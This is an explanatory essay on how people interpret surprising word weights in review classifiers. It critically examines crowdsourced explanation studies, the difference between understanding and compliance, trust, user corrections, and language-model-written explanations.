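A language model can also classify reviews from an instruction, without training on labelled reviews. It has no data on how often a shop's reviews containing "fit" are labelled negative, so it may be less likely to treat a bare mention of fit as a complaint. This may prevent some surprising associations, including ones that would have helped it classify reviews correctly. Examples in the prompt could reintroduce these associations, for instance if every example that mentions fit is negative.

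There is little direct evidence about misleading words in this setting. The nearest sentiment result comes from Ravuru and Srivastava, who used BERT and RoBERTa models trained only on inference to classify SST-2 sentences, much as Qu and colleagues used BART. Both models were about 81% accurate. Retraining them with methods meant to reduce their reliance on shortcuts changed their accuracy by between −3.6 and +3.0 percentage points. The shortcuts from the inference task, which include negation words, apparently had only a modest effect on sentiment classification.

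Familiar combinations of words can mislead prompted models in other tasks. Kang and colleagues gave GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, a version of the trolley problem in which the trolley is heading away from the five people on the track. There is no reason to pull the lever, but the model rejected the statement "You should not pull the lever" 92.1% of the time. According to the scores for single words, the two occurrences of "trolley" contributed most to the error. The interaction scores showed that both occurrences, "pulling" and "lever" together pushed the model towards the answer to the original puzzle. A prompted sentiment classifier could similarly misread a review that uses a stock complaint in a different way, such as "I expected a waste of money and was wrong".

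## The crowdsourced test of the explanations

Qu and colleagues tested their three tools on people because an accurate explanation of a weight can still puzzle its reader. In the second part of their study, 300 participants judged surprising words. Some had a pie chart, example reviews or contextual patterns, and some had no help. The chart helped people answer correctly more often but did not help them give reasons, while the chart and patterns together helped with both. However, people scored higher for agreeing with the classifier, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from understanding.

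### Four words per person

The participants came from Prolific, a website where people take part in research for money, and had just rated ten other words by intuition in the first part of the study. They were between 18 and 63 years old, with an average age of 35, and 183 of them were women. All had completed at least 100 earlier tasks with an acceptance rate of 95% or more. The researchers paid them six dollars each and randomly assigned 50 people to each of six interfaces:

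| Interface | What participants saw besides the questions |
|---|---|
| no tool | nothing |
| examples | 25 positive and 25 negative reviews |
| patterns | short phrases for each label, with sample reviews |
| chart | the word's label distribution |
| examples and chart | both tools, plus the number of positive and negative reviews |
| patterns and chart | both tools, plus the number of reviews for each pattern |

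The combined interfaces first showed the examples or patterns, and participants clicked a button to switch to the chart. In the interface that combined examples with the chart, participants could work out the label distribution from the review counts without opening the chart.

For each of the five product categories, the researchers chose 40 words that their detector had flagged and divided them into sets of four, each with two positively weighted and two negatively weighted words. Six people judged each set, each using a different one of the six interfaces. Every interface was therefore tested on the same 200 words, so none could do better because its words were easier.

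Participants did not see the classifier's weights. They answered five questions about each word:

1. Which sentiment does the word convey? They answered on a slider from very negative to very positive. It had no midpoint, so they had to choose a side.
2. In what situations might a reviewer use the word to convey that sentiment? They could list phrases, sentences or explanations.
3. How confident are you in these two answers, from 1 to 5?
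4. Should the AI system consider the word strong evidence of the sentiment you chose, yes or no?
5. How confident are you in that answer, from 1 to 5?

After the fourth word, participants saw their own judgments next to the classifier's. They then rated, on seven-point scales, how much they agreed with the system, understood it, found the tools helpful and trusted it to predict sentiment. Afterwards they completed two standard questionnaires, the System Usability Scale on ease of use and the NASA-TLX on workload.

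### Scoring the answers

A sentiment judgment was correct if it matched the sign of the word's weight. Guessing at random, or choosing "positive" for all four words, would be right half the time.

The second score also covered the fourth question. An answer counted as correct only if the participant chose the right sentiment and said that the system should consider the word strong evidence. "Yes" was always the right answer to the fourth question, because the researchers had included only words whose removal significantly reduced a classifier's performance, but participants did not know this. Guessing on both questions would give a score of 25%.

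Because the second score includes the first, it can rise even if people are no more willing to accept the words. Suppose a tool raises the share of correct sentiment judgments from 50% to 80%, and people still say "yes" to half of the words they judged correctly. The second score then rises from 25% to 40%.

The third score was the share of a participant's listed situations that were valid. A situation was valid if it was relevant to product reviews, included the word and fitted the sentiment the participant had chosen. Three of the researchers tested these rules on 30 lists, discussed their disagreements and then coded another 30. Their agreement on the second batch was moderate (Fleiss' kappa of 0.58, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). One researcher then coded the rest. Qu and colleagues do not say whether this person knew which interface each list came from. Knowing this could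 have affected how the researcher judged borderline cases.

The last of the three rules makes a high score easier to get than it seems. A participant who wrongly judged "problems" to be negative and wrote "problems with the motor" would get full marks, because the phrase fits the chosen sentiment. A high score therefore shows that people could imagine how reviewers use the word, but they may not have found the use that explains its weight. People who saw patterns could also copy them. Participants listed 3,447 situations, almost three for each word they judged, and most were examples like "problems with the motor" rather than explanations.

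### Right answers and valid reasons

Without a tool, people judged the sentiment correctly 50% of the time and reached 25% on the second score, exactly what guessing would give. For the other interfaces, Qu and colleagues show the averages in bar charts and state in the text which ones differ significantly from the no-tool group:

| Interface | Correct sentiment | Correct sentiment and "yes" | Valid situations |
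|---|---|---|---|
| examples | no significant change | higher | higher |
| patterns | higher | no significant change (p = .056) | higher |
| chart | higher | higher | no significant change |
| examples and chart | higher | higher | no significant change |
| patterns and chart | higher | higher | higher |

Examples alone may have failed on the first score because they don't show how common each label is. The patterns also cover both labels, but they are much easier to compare than fifty full reviews.

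People who had only examples or only patterns also moved the slider to one of its ends significantly less often than people without tools. Qu and colleagues suggest that seeing a similar amount of evidence for both labels made these participants' judgments more moderate. The chart made extreme answers more likely, though no group gave them more than about a quarter of the time.

Examples helped people list valid situations when they were the only tool, but not significantly when the chart was also available. Qu and colleagues take the better result for patterns and chart as a sign that grouped examples help more than ungrouped ones, but that does not explain why examples alone were enough. Perhaps the chart gave people an answer so quickly that they read fewer reviews, or the difference between the two groups is due to chance.

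### Trust, confidence and effort

Compared with the no-tool group, participants who used either combined interface agreed with the system more, felt they understood it better, found the tools more helpful, trusted the system more and rated it as easier to use. The chart alone did not significantly improve any of these ratings, although it had led to more correct answers. This includes the helpfulness rating, even though the no-tool group had no tools to rate.

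The timing of the questionnaire could have inflated some ratings, because participants had just seen how their judgments compared with the classifier's. Those who had matched the classifier on all four words had an obvious reason to agree with it and trust it. But the timing cannot be the whole explanation, because people with only the chart also matched the classifier more often and did not trust it significantly more.

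No interface significantly raised people's confidence in their answers. Average confidence was close to "moderately confident" in every group, including those that did much better than guessing. People who used the chart were right more often but were no more confident, which fits their low opinion of it as an explanation.

Every interface except the chart alone made people take significantly longer to judge a word's sentiment, but only the examples slowed them down significantly over all five questions. People who had already read a list of phrases may have needed less time to think of situations, which would offset some of the reading time.

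None of the tools significantly changed any of the six workload ratings, such as mental demand and frustration. Qu and colleagues conclude that the tools improved performance without increasing workload. The evidence on workload is fairly weak, because a study with 50 people per group can miss a small but real difference. The six ratings also had low internal consistency (a Cronbach's alpha of 0.45, compared with 0.91 for the usability questions), so the researchers had to analyse them separately instead of combining them into a more reliable average.

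### Understanding or compliance

The pie chart nearly reveals the answer to the first question. If it shows that 71% of the reviews containing "problems" are positive, a participant can choose "positive" without understanding why. With balanced training data, that choice will usually match the sign of the word's weight. The improvement in the first score therefore shows that people can read the chart and are willing to rely on it.

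The task also differs from the tools' intended use. A user who finds "problems" on the positive side of a list already knows the sign of the weight and wants to know the reason for it. Participants give something like a reason only when they answer the question about situations, and their score on that question doesn't depend on whether they identified the right sentiment.

Another problem with the second score is that "yes" was always correct. A participant who followed the chart and accepted every word could get full marks on the first two scores, even though someone who understood a word well could lose marks. After seeing "no more problems" next to "problems with", a participant could reasonably conclude that "problems" alone is not strong evidence of sentiment because the sentiment depends on the words around it, but the study counts that answer as an error. This may be one reason that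 patterns alone helped people judge sentiment but did not significantly improve the second score.

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines appropriate reliance as the ability to tell correct AI advice from incorrect advice and to act on the difference. Accepting incorrect advice is over-reliance, and rejecting correct advice is under-reliance. The study of the Amazon words did not test appropriate reliance because every word was a valid cue, so people could reject a valid word but could not accept an invalid one.

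A 2026 experiment with a different kind of AI advice shows why this matters. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), people received advice that was right in 75% of trials, through four interfaces with different amounts of detail. The share of trials in which they rightly followed or rightly overrode the advice rose from 61.8% with the simplest interface to 66.9% with the richest. But people had not become better at recognising bad advice. They followed all advice more often, which raised their score because most of it was good. Someone who follows advice at the same rate q whether or not it is right has an expected score of

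0.75q + 0.25(1 − q) = 0.25 + 0.5q

Following the advice ten percentage points more often adds five points to this score, about as much as the whole improvement in the experiment. For the Amazon words, where every cue was valid, each additional "yes" to a correctly judged word raised the second score.

Qu and colleagues similarly warn that numbers alone may lead people to "superficially accept" that a model is doing the right thing. People who saw only the chart were significantly more likely than the no-tool group to accept a word as strong evidence, but they were not significantly more likely to list valid situations. The researchers recommend showing examples or patterns as well.

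The results support this advice better for patterns than for examples. Like people shown only the chart, people shown examples and the chart accepted more words without listing significantly more valid situations. Unlike the chart-only group, they also trusted the system more. If accepting more words without better reasons is a warning sign, trusting the system more without better reasons should be one too.

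### Comparisons between the tools

The researchers compared each interface with the no-tool group but did not test the interfaces against one another. They based their conclusion that combined tools work best on which interfaces beat the no-tool group and on how many measures, which is weaker evidence than a direct comparison. For example, patterns alone missed significance on the second score (p = .056), but an interface that reached .04 would not necessarily be better.

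With 200 answers per interface, a score near 50% has to differ from the no-tool group's by about ten percentage points to be statistically significant, and probably by more if each person's four answers tend to be alike. Examples alone could therefore have improved sentiment judgments by several points without the study detecting it.

Nineteen measures with five comparisons each make 95 tests, and about five would be significant at the 5% level even if no tool had any effect. Qu and colleagues do not mention correcting for this. They found well over twenty significant differences, so chance cannot explain the overall pattern, but it could explain one or two individual results.

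Only one person judged each word with each interface. The results are enough to compare averages over 200 words, but they provide almost no evidence about any particular word. If the person who saw patterns for "fit" got it right and the person who saw the chart did not, the difference could be due to the tool or the person. The study therefore cannot show whether patterns work better for negated words like "problems" than for requirements like "fit", which no phrase explains.

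### Adding words that people should reject

A new study could separate understanding from compliance by mixing valid words with invalid ones. It would also need to ask a question with a checkable answer, such as "Will this word still be associated with positive reviews in data the classifier has not seen?" The researchers could check the answer for each word against a large set of new reviews.

One way to get invalid words is to train a classifier on a small sample of perhaps 2,000 reviews. Some neutral word will occur in 15 positive and 5 negative reviews by chance, and its apparent link to positive sentiment will disappear in the other 198,000 reviews. The researchers could also create an invalid word by inserting an invented brand name mostly into positive training reviews.

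The valid and invalid words should have similar label distributions and occur in similar numbers of reviews, so that participants can't tell them apart from the chart or the counts alone. The tools would have to use the same small sample for both kinds of word. Participants should know that some words are invalid, but not how many.

These invented results show what such a study could distinguish:

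| Participant | "Yes" to valid words | "Yes" to invalid words | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| guesses | 50% | 50% | 0 points |
| goes along with the tool | 90% | 90% | 0 points |
| looks for a reason | 90% | 30% | 60 points |

A study with only valid words would give the last two participants the same score. A common measure of the ability to tell the two kinds apart is

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

where H is the share of valid words accepted, F is the share of invalid words accepted, and z converts each share to the corresponding point on a standard normal curve. It is 0 for the participant who goes along with the tool and about 1.8 for the one who looks for a reason.

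This test is especially important for the contextual patterns, because the program chooses phrases that sound positive or negative and can find convincing ones even for an invalid word. If "kitchen" seemed to predict praise only by chance, the list might still include "looks great in my kitchen", and a reader could mistake this for the reason. Patterns might therefore lead people to accept more invalid words as well as more valid ones.

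The same three researchers had already tested people on both correct and wrong predictions in *A Study of Explainability Features to Scrutinize Faceted Filtering Results* (Qu, Arguello and Wang, 2021), where 200 people checked film genres that a classifier had predicted from plot summaries. Each person judged ten films with each of four interfaces. In every set of ten, five predictions were correct and five included at least one wrong genre. Participants knew that the system made mistakes, but not how often. One interface showed the classifier's confidence, one highlighted the sentences that had influenced its prediction, one did both, and one did neither.

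The acceptance rates for wrong predictions in this table follow from the reported rates for correct predictions and for all predictions together:

| Interface | Accepted correct predictions | Accepted wrong predictions | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| neither | 81.0% | 65.6% | 15.4 points |
| confidence | 82.0% | 66.6% | 15.4 points |
| highlighted sentences | 80.0% | 59.4% | 20.6 points |
| both | 83.1% | 58.9% | 24.2 points |

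People accepted most predictions, whether right or wrong. The explanations helped mainly by leading people to reject more of the wrong ones, and the interface had no significant effect on how many correct predictions they accepted. A study with only correct predictions would have missed this benefit. Leaving out invalid cues can therefore hide real understanding, and it can also make compliance look like understanding. The film study also compared every pair of interfaces and corrected for the number of comparisons.

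A new study of surprising words would need more participants. Suppose each person used one interface to judge four valid and four invalid words, and the best tool widened the gap in acceptance from 15.4 to 24.2 points, as the two explanations together did in the film study. A study with 50 people per interface would detect this increase about 30% of the time. With 200 people per interface, it would detect it about 80% of the time, if each person's answers were independent of one another. With the same 200 valid words, the larger study would also collect four answers per word for each interface instead of one.

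Researchers could also alter the explanations while keeping the words the same. Some participants could see the chart for "problems" with the two shares swapped, or patterns that do not occur in the reviews. If they accepted the word just as often, something other than the explanation's content must have persuaded them. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) applies this idea to the reasoning that AI models give for moral judgments, varying its correctness and tone to find out which affects people's trust.

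Another way to test explanations is to measure how well people do the task without the classifier. *Why is "Chicago" Predictive of Deceptive Reviews?* (Qu, Guo and Wang, 2025) describes a study in which 220 people tried to spot fake hotel reviews this way. Those who had seen explanations of the predictive words, such as that fake reviews often use prominent place or brand names, did significantly better than those who had seen only the words. They could not have done better by copying the classifier's predictions, because they weren't shown any.

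Product reviews would need a different task, since most people can tell a complaint from praise without training. The researchers could explain "problems" and then ask participants about the weights of "issues" and "hassle" with no tool on the screen. Participants who had understood the role of "no problems" could infer that "no issues" and "no hassle" might have the same effect, while those who had only learned that "problems" is positive would have little to go on.

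## What people conclude from cues they find puzzling

Participants in the Amazon study listed 3,447 situations in which a reviewer might use a word, and Qu and colleagues sorted these answers by type:

| What the answer gave | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| an example of the word in use | 3,030 | 87.9% |
| the word's meaning or usual use | 347 | 10.1% |
| what reviewers imply by mentioning it | 56 | 1.6% |
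| the word's form, such as its tense | 11 | 0.3% |
| only the label distribution | 3 | 0.1% |

One answer, about meaning, was that "wait indicates a slow shipping speed". Another, about form, was that "completely" is an amplifier, typically for negative things.

The instructions probably led to many of the examples, because they allowed phrases as well as explanations, and a phrase takes less effort to write. For "problems", an example like "no problems so far" also serves as an explanation. Explaining "fit", however, requires thinking about what reviewers bother to mention, and only 56 answers contained such reasoning.

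The counts combine all six interfaces, so they don't show whether any of the tools led people to think harder about a word.

### Words highlighted at random

In *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022) showed 50 online workers 150 short sentences from reviews, with the words in different shades of red. A darker shade supposedly meant that the word had mattered more to a sentiment classifier, but the researchers had assigned the shades at random. For each sentence, participants rated from 1 to 7 how important one of the words had been to the model, and they could add a comment. Qu and colleagues cite this experiment as evidence that people invent wrong explanations for puzzling cues, but the researchers did not ask participants for explanations.

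Colour had by far the largest effect on the 7,500 ratings, and it should have been the only influence, since it showed the importance directly. But people also gave higher ratings to longer words, up to about eight letters, and to words in shorter sentences. They rated strongly positive or negative words higher than fairly neutral words of the same colour. Schuff and colleagues suggest that people partly answered the easier question of which words they would have used themselves. One participant gave a red full stop only a 3 because they couldn't see why it would be important.

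If the same happens with real explanations, readers will underrate "minutes" and "zipper" compared with "terrible", even when all three have equally large weights. The evidence for this is limited. In a follow-up with 60 people and scores from integrated gradients, a word's sentiment had no significant effect on ratings, although that study collected fewer ratings per display type. Word length affected ratings in both studies and in a German one on fact-checking, but the effect disappeared when bars replaced the colours.

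The shades of red showed how important a word was but not which sentiment it counted towards, so the experiment cannot show how people react when a word counts towards the "wrong" sentiment, as "problems" does.

### Why "Chicago" suggests a fake review

Lai, Liu and Tan (2020), in *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?*, found people inventing reasons for puzzling cues. They used 1,600 reviews of 20 Chicago hotels. Half came from TripAdvisor, and paid online workers wrote the rest about imagined stays. A linear classifier based on single words classified 86.3% of the test reviews correctly and strongly associated "Chicago" with fakes. The researchers wanted to know whether a short tutorial could teach people what the classifier had learned.

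Sixteen engineering students took a tutorial while thinking aloud. Twelve of them saw example reviews with the predictive words highlighted. All twelve were confused about why those words mattered, and they made up their own reasons to remember them. Seven relied on memorising or matching words, including one who recited, "My husband is deceptive, I is deceptive, Chicago is deceptive". Another student invented a rule about the length of reviews. Some of the theories were good. One student noticed that a fake review "didn't have anything specific to offer", which is close to what earlier research had found.

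Some tutorials included guidelines based on that research. According to the guidelines, fake reviews focus on things outside the hotel, such as a husband or a vacation, and contain more emotional words, verbs, superlatives and phrases like "what a lovely day". Genuine reviews are more concrete, especially about space, and use words like "small" and "bathroom". The guidelines do not mention city names, so a reader has to infer the role of "Chicago" from the rule about concrete detail.

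In the main experiment, 480 people each judged 20 reviews without on-screen help. Accuracy was about 60% after a tutorial. Every tutorial group did better than the group without one, but the difference was significant only for guidelines alone and for randomly chosen examples. No tutorial was significantly better than another, so the experiment gives no evidence that rules teach people more than highlighted examples do. The tutorial that combined guidelines with selected examples was the most popular, and 90% of the people who received it found it helpful, but its advantage over no tutorial was not significant (p = .10).

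In a second experiment, help stayed on the screen during the test. Accuracy rose above 70% when colours showed which words pointed to a fake review and which to a genuine one. Highlighting words without showing which label they pointed to did not significantly improve accuracy. People may therefore have improved largely by following the colours, which doesn't require understanding why a word matters.

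According to Lai and colleagues, "Chicago" is associated with fake reviews because people imagining a stay have no real street or room to remember, so they name the city instead. *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding* (2022) adds that paid workers wrote this collection's fake reviews about Chicago hotels. The genuine reviews are also about Chicago hotels, so this second reason explains the difference only if the assignment prompted the workers to name the city.

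New data could distinguish the two explanations. If a lack of detail is the cause, fake reviews of New York hotels should overuse "New York", whoever writes them. If the assignment is the cause, the pattern should be weaker in fakes by people who weren't given one, such as hotel owners. Either way, "Chicago" would be a poor cue in reviews of New York hotels. Lai and colleagues point out that a guest there might mention Chicago as a specific comparison, the kind of detail found in genuine reviews.

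### Do puzzling cues reduce trust?

Qu and colleagues write that unintuitive explanations can make users lose trust in a model. One study they cite, *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2023), had 26 participants, most of them experienced with machine learning. The participants thought aloud while guessing people's incomes from census data or their professions from online biographies. For each case, they saw a model's prediction and an explanation.

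Some participants treated a feature they disagreed with as evidence against the prediction. Others reinterpreted the case until the feature made sense. One participant saw medical words highlighted in support of the prediction "professor", realised that the person could be a professor of medicine, and accepted the prediction. Participants who had no strong opinion and could not make sense of the explanation tended to accept the model's prediction. A puzzling cue can therefore make people rely on the model too much or too little.

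Each participant judged 16 cases, and the model was wrong about six of them. Explanations that scored individual features did not make people more accurate than they had been without help, and led them to follow more of the wrong predictions. When explanations showed two similar training cases with their true labels, people followed fewer wrong predictions and did better than either they or the model did alone. Chen and colleagues suggest that examples give people the context to form new intuitions about a feature. The study is small and did not compare puzzling cues with plausible ones for the same predictions, so it cannot show how much a puzzling cue reduces trust.

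*How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust* (2019) comes closer to measuring this. It compared classifiers of different quality, with faithful explanations, random ones or none. Adding an explanation to a classifier with 97% accuracy lowered people's self-reported trust. The paper suggests that people expected human-like reasoning and saw statistical associations or nonsense instead. The classifier was nearly always right, so the loss of trust was unwarranted, at least as a judgment of accuracy.

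The study also recorded how people changed their own labels after seeing the system's. By this measure, mistrust was highest when a classifier with 76% accuracy came with random explanations, and trust was highest when the same classifier came with faithful ones. Explanations did not affect trust in a classifier that was right only 3% of the time.

People can also trust a model too much because its explanation contains nothing objectionable. In *How do I fool you?* (2019), 41 domain experts said whether they would trust a model enough to deploy it. They all judged the same model but saw different explanations, and their trust depended mainly on whether race and gender appeared in the explanation. Two of the explanations led people to trust a model they found untrustworthy when they saw how it really worked. Similarly, a shop could avoid awkward questions by leaving "problems" out of its list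 of important words, without changing the classifier.

Some of the disagreement between studies may come from how they measure trust. *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) notes that trust questionnaires are open to bias and misreading, and instead measures how much people relied on a model's output. Its explanations described input changes that would alter the prediction. Reliance rose significantly when an explanation gave a range of values, but not when it gave a single value.

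How much trust a puzzling word should cost depends on how often good classifiers have such words. By Bayes' rule,

P(faulty | odd word) = P(odd word | faulty) × P(faulty) / P(odd word)

Suppose a user thinks there is a 10% chance that a classifier is faulty, then sees an odd word among its top features. If every faulty classifier has at least one such word but only 20% of sound classifiers do, the user's estimate should rise to 36%. If 90% of sound classifiers have one, it should rise only to 11%.

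The second case looks more realistic for reviews, since all five Amazon classifiers performed well, yet each had at least 40 flagged words. Users who see such words as problems and lose trust may be reasoning sensibly from a false belief that a good classifier would use only words that make sense to them. Telling them how common surprising words are could prevent some of that loss before anyone explains a particular word.

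### When users correct the classifier

A user who dislikes a weight may want to change it, but this is risky. *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding* uses "Chicago" first as an example of an irrelevant cue that people can recognise as a sign of a likely error, and later as an example of a counterintuitive cue that could teach people something true about fake reviews. A user who removed the word because it seemed irrelevant might lose the chance to learn from it.

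The kind of correction matters a lot in the invented corpus with "problems". A user could edit the two-word classifier, which has a weight of +1.36 on "problems" and −0.93 on negators. The table shows how many of the 140 reviews that contain "problems" are labelled correctly, both in the original corpus and in the other shop, where most mentions of problems have no negator.

| Change to the classifier | Original shop | Other shop |
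|---|---|---|
| none | 100 | 61 |
| set the weight on "problems" to zero | 20 | 29 |
| reverse its sign | 40 | 79 |
| add the pair feature and retrain | 120 | 111 |

Reversing the sign of the weight for "problems" follows most people's intuition. It causes 60 more errors in the original shop but corrects 18 in the other. Setting the weight to zero seems more cautious but is worse in both shops. The word "no" still has its negative weight, so the classifier treats "no problems" as a complaint. Retraining without "problems" gives the same labels as setting its weight to zero.

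The most successful correction relies on the user also knowing that "problems" is negative except after a word like "no". Users can't express this in an interface that lets them change only the sign or size of a weight. Letting them mark "no problems" as a phrase would help more.

People can also correct individual predictions, and the hotel reviews provide some evidence of how well they do it. Participants in three conditions of Lai and colleagues' second experiment saw the classifier's prediction for each review. They could have scored about 86% by always accepting it, but they did considerably worse. Of the 320 people who had highlights with a direction, with or without the prediction, only 26 beat the classifier on their 20 reviews. For reviews like those in the training data, people's corrections usually lowered accuracy. The experiment did not include hotels in other cities, where a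 person might notice that "Chicago" no longer means the same thing.

The value of a correction also depends on what the user knows about the task. *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding* proves, within a formal model, that an explanation computed only from a classifier cannot reveal the classifier's errors to someone who knows nothing about the task. For example, an alien could learn from highlighted words that a classifier links "basketball" to sport, but not whether that link is correct.

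Most people can tell a favourable review from a complaint, so they can check "problems" by reading the reviews that contain it and seeing how often the classifier is wrong. This is a better check than judging whether the word's weight looks right. The paper suggests including such error rates in explanations. For the two-word classifier, the explanation would state that 71% of its labels are correct when a review contains "problems".

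### Reasons written by a language model

A language model could write an explanation for every surprising weight in a few seconds. If asked about "problems", it would probably mention phrases like "no problems", because it has learned how people write reviews. That answer would be correct, but the model could give it without seeing any of the shop's data. For a less familiar word, it could give an equally fluent answer that is wrong.

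Experts may not notice the difference. In *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied machine-written hypotheses about how a language model's play changed as it learned the board game Diplomacy. One set came from language models that had summarised records of the games, and others came from a sparse autoencoder, which breaks down a neural network's activity into simpler features. Three experts rated the hypotheses from the summaries most helpful, at an average of 0.90 on a scale from 0 to 1.

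The researchers then asked 32 people which of two short excerpts came from later in training, with and without a hypothesis to guide them. Of the 18 hypotheses, eight improved accuracy, by up to 52 percentage points, and ten reduced it, by up to 48. Five of the six hypotheses from the summaries made people less accurate. The results for individual hypotheses are rough because the study collected only 277 answers. The short excerpts also put the summaries at a disadvantage, because the summaries describe strategies that develop over a whole game. But the experts' ratings were clearly a poor guide to whether a hypothesis would help people with this task.

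A reason for a word's weight is easier to check than these hypotheses, which describe behaviour in a game. A developer could ask the language model to explain the weight on "problems" twice, once with its real sign and once with the sign reversed. If both answers sound equally convincing, the first answer's fluency is not evidence that it is true. Giving the language model real training reviews would help, but it could still pick out phrases that fit its existing explanation.

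A stronger check is to ask for a reason that implies something the developer can count or test. "Satisfied buyers write 'no problems'" implies that most positive reviews with "problems" also contain a negator, and that the word's weight would fall if those reviews were removed. The equally plausible reason "Customers appreciate having their problems solved" implies that phrases like "solved my problems" are common in positive reviews. In the invented corpus, 90 of the 100 positive reviews with "problems" contain a negator, so the second reason could account for few of them.
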